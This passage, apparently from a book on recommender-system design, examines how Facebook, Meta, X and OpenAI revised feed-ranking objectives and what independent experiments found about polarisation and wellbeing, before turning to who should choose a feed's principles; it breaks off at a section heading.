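Neither Hagey and Horwitz nor Metz reports that Facebook compared users' wellbeing before and after the change, so friendships may have benefited while political discussion got worse. The documents are strong evidence of harmful side effects, but much weaker evidence about whether the change improved wellbeing, as Zuckerberg said he wanted.

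### How Facebook revised the formula

Facebook corrected MSI quickly where it hurt growth, but changes meant to reduce anger and misinformation took much longer. In April 2018, the company found that the new formula was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. By the end of September, it had identified 11 countries where it combined MSI with more recommended video. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that MSI no longer helped increase visits.

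The reaction emojis are the clearest example. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, trace their weights through the documents for the Washington Post:

| Period | "Angry" | "Love" | Like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A reaction takes slightly more effort than a like, so staff took it as a sign that the post had made a stronger impression. But people also tap "angry" to object to a post, and this made Facebook show them more posts of that kind. One employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and clickbait. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and low-quality news. Proposals to reduce the weight of angry reactions circulated from July of that year,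 and the company rejected them twice.

Some employees hesitated on principle, pointing out that anger is a basic human emotion and that protest movements against corrupt governments may depend on it. Vendrov and Nixon had similarly worried about a feed that hides justified outrage. The same reaction also means different things in different places. According to a 2019 note that Metz quotes, people in Myanmar found a "haha" on a serious post insulting, though it earned as many points as "love". The final choice between a weight of 0 and 0.5 for "angry" depended partly on which would be easier to defend in public, and staff consulted the communications department about this.

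When the weight on angry reactions fell to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity didn't change. Angry reactions were much rarer than likes, which helps explain why activity held steady. People tapped "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, so even at four points each, angry reactions added only 1.7 billion points a week, less than 3% of the points from likes. The weight barely changed the total, though it strongly affected which political posts reached the top.

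Other fixes met more resistance because they could lower MSI. Part of the formula, known as "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In tests, weakening this part for political and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending it. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Two years after introducing MSI as a way to improve wellbeing, the company was treating a possible fall in MSI as a reason not to correct the metric's side effects.

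Facebook also lowered the scores of posts it considered harmful, but this could be useless when a score was very high. The average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts had reached a billion. A harmful post with a billion points would still be at the top of the feed if the system halved its score. A constraint that removed the post, or placed it below all others, would have worked at any score.

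The company also used weights to promote its own products rather than to improve users' wellbeing. It wanted people to broadcast live video, so it gave live videos up to 600 times the usual weight, which helped several low-quality ones spread extremely fast. After the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, it capped the multiplier at 60.

### From comments to surveys, and back to politics

Facebook began to rely more on what users said about posts. In May 2019 it started surveying people about which links were worth their time, and in August it extended the surveys to photos and videos, according to updates in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019). *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (Gupta, 2021) announced a further expansion. Meta now combines the predicted answers with other predictions in what it calls a post's relevance score.

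Political posts got the most thorough revision. Stepanov and Gupta (2021), in *Political Content in Feeds*, explained that users didn't want politics to take over their feeds, and the page's later updates record what the company did about it:

- In August 2021 it began to expand tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts, and more to predicted negative feedback.
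- In May 2022 it reported that people in these tests said they saw less content they didn't find valuable. It applied the change worldwide in July.
- In April 2023 it said it was giving more weight to surveys about which posts people found informative, worth their time or meaningful.
- In January 2025 it changed its approach again. By May of that year, people who wanted less political content had to turn off a default setting.

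The survey result was encouraging but narrow. Social Media Today quotes a Wall Street Journal report that views of high-quality news publishers fell more than views of outlets users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022. Facebook had reduced something people disliked but also lost some of what they needed, as the invented team did when its rule removed news of a hospital closure.

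Meta cited feedback both when it reduced political content and when it reversed that policy. Either users' wishes or the company's may have changed between 2021 and 2025. If the company had stated in 2021 which survey results would make it reverse the policy, outsiders could now check which explanation fits.

### Meta's interest survey

Meta's more recent work on Reels, its short videos, has the more modest aim of showing people videos that match what they "genuinely care about", as an engineering blog post from the company put it. Instead of inferring this from likes and watch time, Meta asks randomly chosen users each day, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and they answer on a scale from 1 to 5.

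The engineers trained a small model to predict the answers from the main ranking model's existing predictions, such as the chance of a like. The team compared it with the company's older rule for guessing interests:

| Measure | What it means | Older rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | Share of supposed matches that were real matches | 48.3% | 63.2% |
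| Recall | Share of real matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

When the older rule labeled a video as matching someone's interests, it was wrong more than half the time. The new model is clearly better, but more than a third of its matches are still wrong. Meta uses the model's predictions cautiously, as a term in the value formula that moderately raises or lowers a video's score. It also uses them at an earlier stage to find videos the system would otherwise never have considered.

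In an A/B test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. If 40% of ratings had been high before, a relative rise of 5.4% would bring them to 42.2%. This is a real improvement in how people rated their videos, but Meta trained the model on the same survey question it used to measure the gain. Asking a separate question, such as whether people were glad the next day that they had watched, would show whether the gain extended beyond those ratings.

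According to the blog post, every use of the survey model also improved the company's "tier 0" retention metric. Engineers reserve labels like "tier 0" for a product's most important metrics. A second Meta study is a more direct example of judging a survey by whether people come back.

### Which question brings people back?

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues looked for a survey question that predicts retention. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they put three questions to users of a large video feed in 18 countries. About 59,000 people answered a question about interests, 76,000 answered "Was this video worth your time?", and another 64,000 answered a new question about how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this".

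The researchers first trained a model on people's past activity, their behaviour that day and the kind of video they had seen, to predict who would return the next day. They then added people's answers to the model, one question at a time.

| Information given to the model | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 73.0% |
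| Likely to return for more | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Matches your interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the new question improved the accuracy of the predictions by a statistically significant amount. This isn't surprising, since it asks people whether they will do what the model is meant to predict. "Worth your time" asks people to judge time they have already spent, which is closer to what they want on reflection, but it didn't make the predictions more accurate. A team that chose its survey question by predictive accuracy would therefore discard the one that more plausibly measures what is good for people.

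The test doesn't even reliably identify the question whose answers a company can use to increase retention. Answers about interests barely helped to predict who would return, yet Meta's other project used them to change the feed and reported that retention improved. Conversely, a person who says she will be back may be describing her habits rather than the video, so her answer can predict her behaviour very well without showing the company which videos would change it.

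Bakhshi and colleagues then put their question to work. They trained a model to predict the answer for any user and video, leaving out neutral answers, and adjusted each video's score:

- If the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed bonus.
- If it is below 0.38, the video loses points in proportion to how far below it is.
- Anything in between keeps its score.

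For example, with a bonus of 0.1 and a penalty rate of 0.5, a video with a predicted chance of 0.8 gains 0.1 points and one with a chance of 0.1 loses 0.14. The researchers chose the upper threshold so that 80% of the bonuses would go to videos people really wanted more of. They accepted more mistakes at the lower threshold, where the target was 60%.

Over a 14-day A/B test, visits per user rose by 0.03% (margin of error 0.026 percentage points), or about three extra visits for every 10,000. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36%, and taps on "not interested" fell by 2.6%. If the company looked only at visits, it would see almost no improvement, and it would prefer a version that raised visits by 0.04% while complaints went up.

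Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks of data can't establish longer-term effects on user value. For the next revision, they suggest surveys about whole sessions, whose results a system could use directly as its objective instead of as an adjustment to an existing score. That would give users' opinions more weight in the ranking, but retention would remain the final objective if the company still launched only versions that increased it.

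### Are people who come back satisfied?

Meta could reply that people come back to things that are good for them. Zuckerberg made this argument in February 2026, when he testified in a Los Angeles trial over whether Instagram and YouTube had addicted a young user. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that he told the jury of his "basic assumption" that people do more of something if it is valuable to them. Mark Lanier, the plaintiff's lawyer, asked whether people might also do more of something because they are addicted. Zuckerberg said this "can be true" but that he didn't think it applied here.

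His assumption is reasonable for many products. People who dislike a restaurant rarely go back, and a feed full of boring videos will lose its users. Retention is also harder to inflate than clicks, because a misleading headline can get a click today but make the reader less likely to return next week. A company that doesn't survey its users would do much better to track retention than watch time.

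But the argument holds only if users have a fair idea of what a visit is worth to them, can act on it, and don't lose much else by leaving. In the two-selves model, Ben kept returning to a more tempting feed that gave him less than before. The students who wished TikTok didn't exist came back because their friends were there. Next-day return is a particularly weak sign of satisfaction, since a habit or a notification can bring users back before they have had time to reconsider. It can also miss satisfied users like Ana, who has no reason to come back the next day once a video has taught her to fix her tap.

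A company could find out how much this matters by asking returning users whether they are glad they came. Suppose it does so for 100 users on each of two feeds:

| | Old feed | New feed |
|---|---|---|
| Returned and were glad | 60 | 55 |
| Returned and regretted it | 20 | 28 |
| Didn't return | 20 | 17 |

Retention rises from 80% to 83%, so the company would launch the new feed. But fewer people are glad they came, and the number who regret it rises by 40%. If most real changes moved the first two rows in the same direction, retention would be a good guide. Meta has enough users and survey data to check this, and doing so would be more useful than finding another survey question that predicts whether users return.

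The courts have influenced Meta more directly than this argument has. The jury in Los Angeles saw internal documents projecting that daily Instagram use would rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, and said he had stopped giving teams goals for it. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states that its platforms were addictive, according to CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* (2026). The settlement ended the states' trial early, so we don't know whether a court would have accepted Zuckerberg's account.

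### X's "unregretted user-seconds"

Musk's stated goal for X, "unregretted user-seconds", deals with the weakness of retention in a single word. The company would count the time people spend and leave out the time they wish they had back:

unregretted user-seconds = total seconds × (1 − share of time regretted)

In January 2024, Musk reported only total user seconds. *Elon Musk's new 'user seconds' metric is another curious chapter* (Robison, 2024) describes a graph Musk posted with a seven-day average of 360.7 billion seconds, or about 100 million hours. Musk called this figure the "hardest to game". A source at the company told Robison that it also excludes bots, which count as active users whenever they are logged in.

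Total user seconds don't measure whether people regret their time, though they may be harder to fake than account numbers. Robison suggested that many heavy users stay on X to watch Musk cause a scene and then complain about it. Each second they spend doing this counts as much as a second spent reading something useful. If users regretted 30% of their time, the 360.7 billion seconds would include 252 billion unregretted ones. If total time then rose by 10% and the share regretted rose to 40%, Musk could announce a record 397 billion seconds even though unregretted seconds had fallen to 238 billion.

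The formula in the code that X released in 2026 also has no term for regret. A second of viewing counts the same whether or not the user later regrets it. The negative terms do capture some dissatisfaction, and they are strong. In August, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of a "not interested" tap cancelled out 108 seconds of expected viewing. But these taps record annoyance with a particular post or author, so they miss any regret felt by someone who enjoys every post but keeps scrolling until two in the morning.

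X's managers could still use survey answers to decide which changes to launch, but their changes to the public weights since August show no clear move towards measuring regret.

A company that only wanted to report regret could measure it cheaply. If X asked 1,000 randomly chosen users each month what share of the previous day's time they regretted, it could estimate the average to within about three percentage points. People's answers would be imperfect, but a rise from 30% to 40% would still be clear, and X could subtract regretted time from the "unregretted" number Musk announces.

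### OpenAI's test for Sora

OpenAI made the most explicit promise. On 30 September 2025 it launched Sora, an app for making short AI videos and watching other people's in a feed. Critics expected a stream of worthless clips that people couldn't stop watching. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, responded that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that using Sora had made their lives better, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says OpenAI would shut down Sora app*. If they didn't, OpenAI would make "significant changes", and if it couldn't fix the problem, it would discontinue the app.

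OpenAI also promised to "periodically poll users on their wellbeing", according to O'Brien (2025), in *OpenAI says it's worried about 'doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds'*. Together, the promises contained most of a revision cycle: a standard, a way to collect evidence and a consequence for failure.

OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) added four principles for the ranking:

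- Optimise for creativity and participation instead of passive scrolling.
- Put users in control of what they see.
- Favour content from people they are connected to.
- Balance safety with freedom of expression.

OpenAI expected to learn from real use and said it would "adjust the details—in service of these principles". The ranking favored connection, while the safety principle set limits on content such as videos that promote unhealthy dieting or exist mainly as engagement bait. Altman's test applied to the app as a whole and was not part of the ranking formula.

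The ranking used familiar signals, such as views, likes, comments, remixes of other people's videos and requests to see less of something. OpenAI could also draw on a user's ChatGPT history unless she turned this off. The company wanted to predict what people would like to see and build on. Wellbeing wasn't among the signals, which is sensible if the polls were meant as an independent check. But it meant that the feed could get better at everything OpenAI predicted without improving users' lives, and OpenAI would learn this only from the polls.

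User control could also work against the test. People could tell the feed what they were in the mood for, and Altman said it would help them towards longer-term goals such as getting fit. On a weekday evening, Ana is in the mood for comedy clips, though her longer-term goal is to learn Portuguese. Altman added that if someone truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry", OpenAI would help with that too. A user who accepted that offer might later say that Sora had made her life worse.

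The test also had practical problems. Users had to guess what their lives would have been like without the app, and some would defend their choice of app however it had affected them. OpenAI could have checked their answers by paying randomly chosen users to stay off the app, as Allcott and colleagues did with Facebook. Requiring only a majority is also crude, because an app could pass if it slightly improved the lives of 51% of users and ruined the lives of the other 49%.

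The result would also have depended heavily on who counted as a user. Suppose 100 people try the app, 70 quit within weeks, and 20 of the remaining 30 say that it has improved their lives. Sora passes with 67% if OpenAI asks only current users, but fails with 20% if it asks everyone who tried the app. This would have mattered because interest in the app faded quickly. It topped Apple's App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January 2026 downloads had dropped by 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*.

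On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, and the app shut down on 26 April. The company said it wanted to narrow its focus and free up computing power, which was scarce across the industry and which Sora used heavily. Axios' report mentions neither Altman's test nor any poll results. The closure therefore isn't evidence that Sora failed the test, or that OpenAI would have kept its promise if Sora had failed. The announcement came 175 days after the launch, six days before the earliest users would have reached the six months they were supposed to look back on.

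## What have independent experiments found?

Outside researchers can test feeds that a company would have little commercial reason to try. In the past few years they have done so on Facebook, Reddit, X and Bluesky, mostly to see whether a different ranking can reduce affective polarisation (dislike of people who support the other political party). Some rankings have reduced it slightly. None of these experiments has shown that a new ranking makes people happier with their lives, although small effects could easily have gone undetected.

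### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report the most ambitious test so far. Their 9,386 American participants installed a browser extension on desktop computers. When a participant opened Facebook, Reddit or X, the extension sent roughly the first 50 items the platform had chosen to the researchers' server. For participants outside the control group, the server reordered the items and sometimes added or removed posts. The control group's items also went through the server but kept the platform's order, so everyone had the same delay. The experiment lasted six months around the 2024 presidential election, though the new rankings had been running for only three or four months when participants answered the final survey.

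The researchers chose two of the rankings themselves, and expert judges helped to pick the other three from a competition:

- Uprank Bridging moves posts and comments up if they show qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moves insults, threats and moral outrage down.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defy expectations about either party, such as one about Texas producing more solar energy than California.
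- Diverse Approval replaces posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model expects both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find valuable.
- Add News inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

In the table, the first three columns of results are in standard deviations and the last two in minutes a day. Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

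| Ranking | Polarisation | Reported experience | Wellbeing | Time on Facebook | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
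| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 | −0.38* | +0.19 |
| All five, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 | −0.37* | +0.32* |

The polarisation index combines how warmly people feel towards each party's voters with how comfortable they are having friends in each party. On a scale from 0 to 100, people felt about 40 points warmer towards their own side than towards the other, and the new rankings narrowed that gap by about 1.5 points. In recent decades, the gap has grown by roughly that much every two and a half years. About half of the change in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, and someone who wants more mutual respect may not count that half as progress.

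Participants also reported slightly worse experiences. The researchers asked whether, in the past two weeks, participants had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The decline in experience would still be significant after a strict correction for testing the ten main outcomes the researchers had planned, but the fall in polarisation wouldn't. The best reasons to believe polarisation fell are that all five estimates are in the same direction and that an earlier experiment on X had a similar result.

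Add News shows that a feed can do better on one principle while people like it less. It had the largest estimated effect on polarisation and the worst effect on experience, and it didn't measurably improve people's knowledge of the news. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the team hadn't tested the rankings enough with users, or that news about the other side is depressing. The survey may also partly explain the effect on experience, since a person who reads about a war could say that it affected her negatively and still be glad to know about it.

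A company that cared about both polarisation and users' experience would consider Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic first. It reduced polarisation by almost as much as Add News, and its effect on experience was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment was too small to show which of the two reduces polarisation more, so the company would need a larger one to find out.

The effects on time were mixed. The published averages are 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, 0.2 fewer on Reddit and 0.32 more on X. The Facebook drop was about 7% of participants' time there, since they averaged about five and a half minutes a day with the extension running. Meta has reported a 0.03% rise in visits as a gain, so it would very likely consider a 7% loss of time significant.

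The averages are also doubtful because they almost exactly match the supplement's figures for the two bridging rankings alone. A simple average of all five rankings would be 0.29 fewer minutes on Facebook, 0.12 fewer on Reddit and only 0.13 more on X. Diverse Approval, which chose posts for their appeal to both parties, cut time on X by half a minute. Less polarisation can evidently accompany more use of a platform, but this depends on the platform and the ranking.

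### How large an effect on wellbeing could it have missed?

Stray and colleagues measured wellbeing with the WHO-5, a questionnaire about the past two weeks. People say how often they felt cheerful, calm and active, how often they woke up rested, and how often their days were full of things that interested them. The estimated effect of the five rankings together was −0.003 SD, with a standard error of 0.019. The 95% confidence interval is therefore

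−0.003 ± 1.96 × 0.019, or from −0.040 to 0.034 SD

If the two questionnaires are comparable, that makes a gain unlikely to be as large as the 0.060 SD that Allcott and colleagues measured when people left Facebook. But by the earlier rule for sample sizes, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least 2.8 standard errors, or 0.053 SD. It would have detected an effect of 0.02 SD less than one time in five.

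The results for individual rankings are even less certain, because each had only about 1,400 people. Challenging Stereotypes could have raised wellbeing by up to 0.068 SD, and Add News could have lowered it by up to 0.071 SD. Either effect would be larger than the effect of leaving Facebook.

The bigger problem is that the experiment changed only a little of people's social media use. The extension recorded about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms combined, whereas half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. Their answers included other platforms and may be too high, but most of what they saw was probably still in its usual order. If the same rankings reached ten times as much of their use and the effects grew in proportion, the interval would run from −0.40 to 0.34 SD, which includes both a larger benefit than therapy typically brings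 and a serious harm. Effects may not grow in proportion, but we can't tell from the experiment what would happen if a platform changed everything its users saw.

### Less hostile feeds

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports the earlier experiment on X, which targeted only posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The researchers used a language model to find these posts. They recruited 1,256 American users in the summer of 2024 and observed them for ten days, changing their feeds for the last seven. In one group, a browser extension moved these posts far down the feed, and in another it added more of them. Each group had its own control group.

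People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees cooler. These changes aren't quite comparable with the 1.5-point change in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, because that figure also reflects how people felt about their own side.

In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower out of 100 and their sadness about 4 points lower. They did not report feeling calmer or more excited. When the researchers later asked about the whole week, they found no significant difference in emotions. Either the effect was brief or the later question, which had five possible answers, was too coarse to detect it.

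Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in engagement, but a test of this size could have missed changes that a company would care about. People shown fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of the posts they saw, compared with 0.74% in their control group. This 38% difference could be due to chance, but a real fall that large would worry most product managers.

William Brady and colleagues avoided browser extensions by working on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how they randomly gave 2,000 Democrats and Republicans one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest posts first, and one reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters and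 favoured constructive posts over toxic ones. After the election, the engagement feed contained nearly 80% more moral outrage than the chronological feed.

People with the engagement feed came to think their network was more hostile to the other party. More surprisingly, they thought it was less tolerant of toxic posts than it really was. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives Brady's explanation that toxic posts often start fights, and that people who see the fights conclude that others disapprove.

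The redesigned feed reduced outrage and toxicity, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. But according to an online summary of the paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, people rated the posts in the redesigned feed as slightly less enjoyable. If that is right, a company that ranked posts by how much users enjoyed each one could end up with a platform they enjoyed less, so it would also need to ask how much they enjoyed the whole visit.

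According to the same summary, the redesigned feed had no significant effect on animosity. Brady and colleagues had planned their study to detect effects of about 0.2 SD, more than seven times the average effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. It could have missed an effect that small, so its result doesn't contradict the other experiments. The summary also reports that 5% of participants accounted for three-quarters of all engagement with toxic posts. A feed that learns from all users' clicks could therefore show people toxic posts that few of them had clicked on.

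### Posts that people rate highly can mislead them

Facebook and Meta's Reels team have both asked users to rate posts. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2026) found that favourable ratings can coincide with less accurate beliefs.

*Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, from the University of Copenhagen, compares five ways to choose posts for a feed: at random, by total engagement, by approval from the reader's own political side, by approval from both sides, and by how much a post was likely to improve the accuracy of the group's beliefs. Five hundred Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short arguments about six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs, saw three of these arguments as posts in a small imitation of a feed,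 and stated their beliefs again.

Posts that the reader's own side had approved of left people with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other selection, yet readers rated these posts as more insightful. A company that asked "Was this insightful?" and trained its feed on the answers would have made its users less well informed but more pleased with what they read. Users don't always rate partisan posts more highly, though. In Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, they rated the political posts chosen by the algorithm below the alternative.

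*Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) notes that neither of the two alternatives worked best in every case. Choosing posts that both sides liked increased agreement on some topics, and choosing posts for accuracy helped mainly on questions with a known answer. Three posts in an artificial feed can't show what months of reading would do. But the experiment gives companies a good reason to check accuracy separately, because users' ratings may not reveal problems with it.

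### Why did the 2020 election experiments find no effect?

Academics working with Meta had already tested several changes to Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election, with discouraging results. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarisation and political knowledge didn't change significantly. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues studied 23,377 Facebook users from late September to late December 2020 and showed some of them less content from sources that shared their politics. This also had no measurable effect on political attitudes.

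One explanation is that these experiments selected posts by recency or source. Guess and colleagues found that a chronological feed showed people less uncivil content on Facebook but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and these changes may have offset each other. Similarly, a post from the other party can be a thoughtful argument or an insult. The later experiments selected posts by what they expressed, which is closer to what the researchers wanted to change.

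The effects may also have been too small to detect. A simple comparison needs nearly 18,000 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.03 SD, but the like-minded sources experiment had about 23,000 in total. Stray and colleagues needed fewer people because they also used each person's earlier answers. The academics at Meta had earlier answers too, so sample size may be only part of the explanation.

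A third possibility is that switching an algorithm off doesn't undo what it has done. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave active American users either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the shift persisted after people returned to the chronological feed. If seven weeks can have lasting effects, three months without the algorithm might not reverse years of using it. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off could therefore wrongly suggest that it had no effect.

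### When the recommender learns from the test

Short experiments can also mislead because the recommender keeps learning while they run. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. For about a week in 2022, the platform promoted videos of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a bonus to the videos' scores for a random 10% of users, and it removed the bonus for each user once one of these videos had appeared in their feed.

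The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. In a sample of 200,000 people, those eligible for the bonus used the app 14.75% more at night than the control group during the campaign, although fewer than one in five received a reminder. Their total use rose by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the campaign, their night-time use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign taught the recommender something about its users:

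1. Before the campaign, the system rarely showed some people celebrity videos, so it had little chance to find out whether they liked them.
2. The bonus put a celebrity video in their feeds.
3. Some people responded to it as they would to any video they enjoyed, and the system updated its picture of their tastes.
4. After the bonus ended, it continued to recommend more entertainment to them.

Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommendations rose 3.9% for games and fell 2.4% for books and 1.3% for current affairs. The share for celebrity entertainment rose only 0.6%, which is surprising if the recommender had mainly learned that users liked celebrities. Habit might explain some of the lasting effect, as in the experiment that paid people to use their apps less. The platform could separate the two explanations by stopping the recommender from learning from the reminders for half of the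 people who saw them.

Luo and colleagues describe the result as a better match between users and videos. That assumes that what people watch at three in the morning shows what they want. The platform told these users to go to bed, so it apparently doubted this assumption.

A calmer feed could backfire in the same way. Suppose a team hides political arguments from Ana for a week, and she watches tours of beautiful homes instead. She is less angry at the end of the week, so the team launches the change. But the recommender shows her more home tours because she watched the first ones, and a month later her feed is full of them and she has begun to dislike her flat. A one-week test would record only the improvement. To detect the later harm, the team would have to keep surveying users for months and track which kinds of posts replaced the arguments.

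The browser-extension experiments have this problem too, because the platforms kept learning from what participants did in the rearranged feeds. Seven days may have been too short for this effect to appear. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, so their final survey probably captured most of the adjustment, though only barely for the rankings that started on Facebook in late October.

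### What outsiders can't change

A browser extension doesn't affect phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling. It also can't influence what people write. Too few people saw the new rankings to make politicians and journalists change their posts, as in Facebook's early tests of "meaningful social interactions".

Stray and colleagues expect a full launch to reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, because the ranking would reach phones, authors would gain readers by being constructive, and people who had become less hostile would share fewer hostile posts. This is plausible, but authors respond to what a system measures, which may differ from what its designers intended. The researchers originally planned to reward posts for nuance, but dropped the idea because their classifier mostly picked out long comments. If a platform had launched that ranking, it would have encouraged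 people to write longer posts.

Some members of the team are now building GreenEarth, a set of open-source feeds for Bluesky and related apps. If enough people use them, authors will have a reason to write for the new rankings, and the researchers can see whether posts become more constructive or merely score better.

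## Who should choose the principles and check the results?

The team behind GreenEarth will decide what counts as constructive in its feeds, just as Facebook's staff decided what counted as a meaningful interaction. The company, each user, a group drawn from everyone the feed affects, or the state could make such decisions. Companies can revise an objective fastest, and users know most about their own goals. Groups can settle conflicts between people, and states can force a company to accept a decision it dislikes. Whoever decides, someone else should check the results, because people who set an objective are tempted to judge it by the numbers it was designed to raise.

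### The company

The best argument for leaving the choice to the company is that it has the data, can run experiments, and can change a weight within a day.

Spotify is an example of a company choosing its own principle. On music services, a few stars tend to get most of the listening, and a service that satisfies listeners but not artists will lose the artists. Stray and colleagues describe how Spotify's researchers settled on a definition of fairness that suits its business: a playlist is fair if it contains songs by artists at different levels of popularity. Software can check this quickly, but a folk singer might think fairness has more to do with genre or pay, and she has no say in the definition.

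Spotify's case is easy because fairness to lesser-known artists also helps it keep them. A company is a much less reliable judge when a principle would cost it money. Prem, Neidhardt and colleagues point out in *Digital Humanism and Norms in Recommender Systems* (2023) that many recommenders already follow an unstated norm of maximising profit. Adding a principle about wellbeing doesn't remove that norm. A company may also judge its own results too favourably, as Facebook did when it used the same points system to rank posts and to measure success.

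### The user

If users decide, Ana can ask for Portuguese lessons and Ben for football, and neither has to accept a company's idea of a good life. That avoids much of the paternalism objection. Stray and colleagues add that many of the problems with recommenders ease when people say what they want, as they do in a search engine or an online shop. The most troubling side effects come from feeds that need almost no input from users, such as those with autoplay or endless scrolling.

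Some controls let people choose a whole feed, as Bluesky's users can from feeds that outsiders have built. Others are sliders that set some of the weights in the value formula. A third kind accepts written instructions, as Sora's feed did. Suppose Ana writes, "More Portuguese, no political quarrels, and comedy only after nine." A language model could turn this into a bonus for lessons, a rule against quarrels and a block on comedy before nine, which the ranking would then apply. But her instructions are ambiguous, because the report on the warehouse that cheats its workers might count as a political quarrel. A well-designed feed would show Ana its interpretation and a few examples of what it was about to hide, so that she could add, "But keep the local news."

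Only 1% or 2% of people use such controls, according to the operators at the 2020 workshop. If 2% of users gained 0.06 SD from a control, as much as people gained from leaving Facebook, the average gain across all users would be 0.0012 SD. A change to the default feed that helped every user by 0.002 SD would do more good in total.

The low figure doesn't prove that people are content with the default. In the phone experiment, most people who were offered time limits used them after getting help from the researchers. A feed that asked every user a simple question once a month would probably get far more answers than a settings menu, though the people in the experiment had volunteered and most users haven't.

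Even a popular control can leave users at a disadvantage. Prem and colleagues describe how the company learns more about its users with every recommendation, while users often can't see the company's aims. Ana can't easily tell whether a slider marked "less politics" actually shows her less politics. The researchers propose that people keep the profile of their tastes outside the platform, so they can inspect it, correct it and take it to another service.

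User control works worst when one person's feed affects other people. Stray and colleagues give the example of driving directions that send traffic through quiet neighbourhoods. Every driver may be happy with the route, but nobody has asked the residents. Similarly, no slider on a user's phone would have protected the shopkeeper from the rumour.

### A group of the people affected

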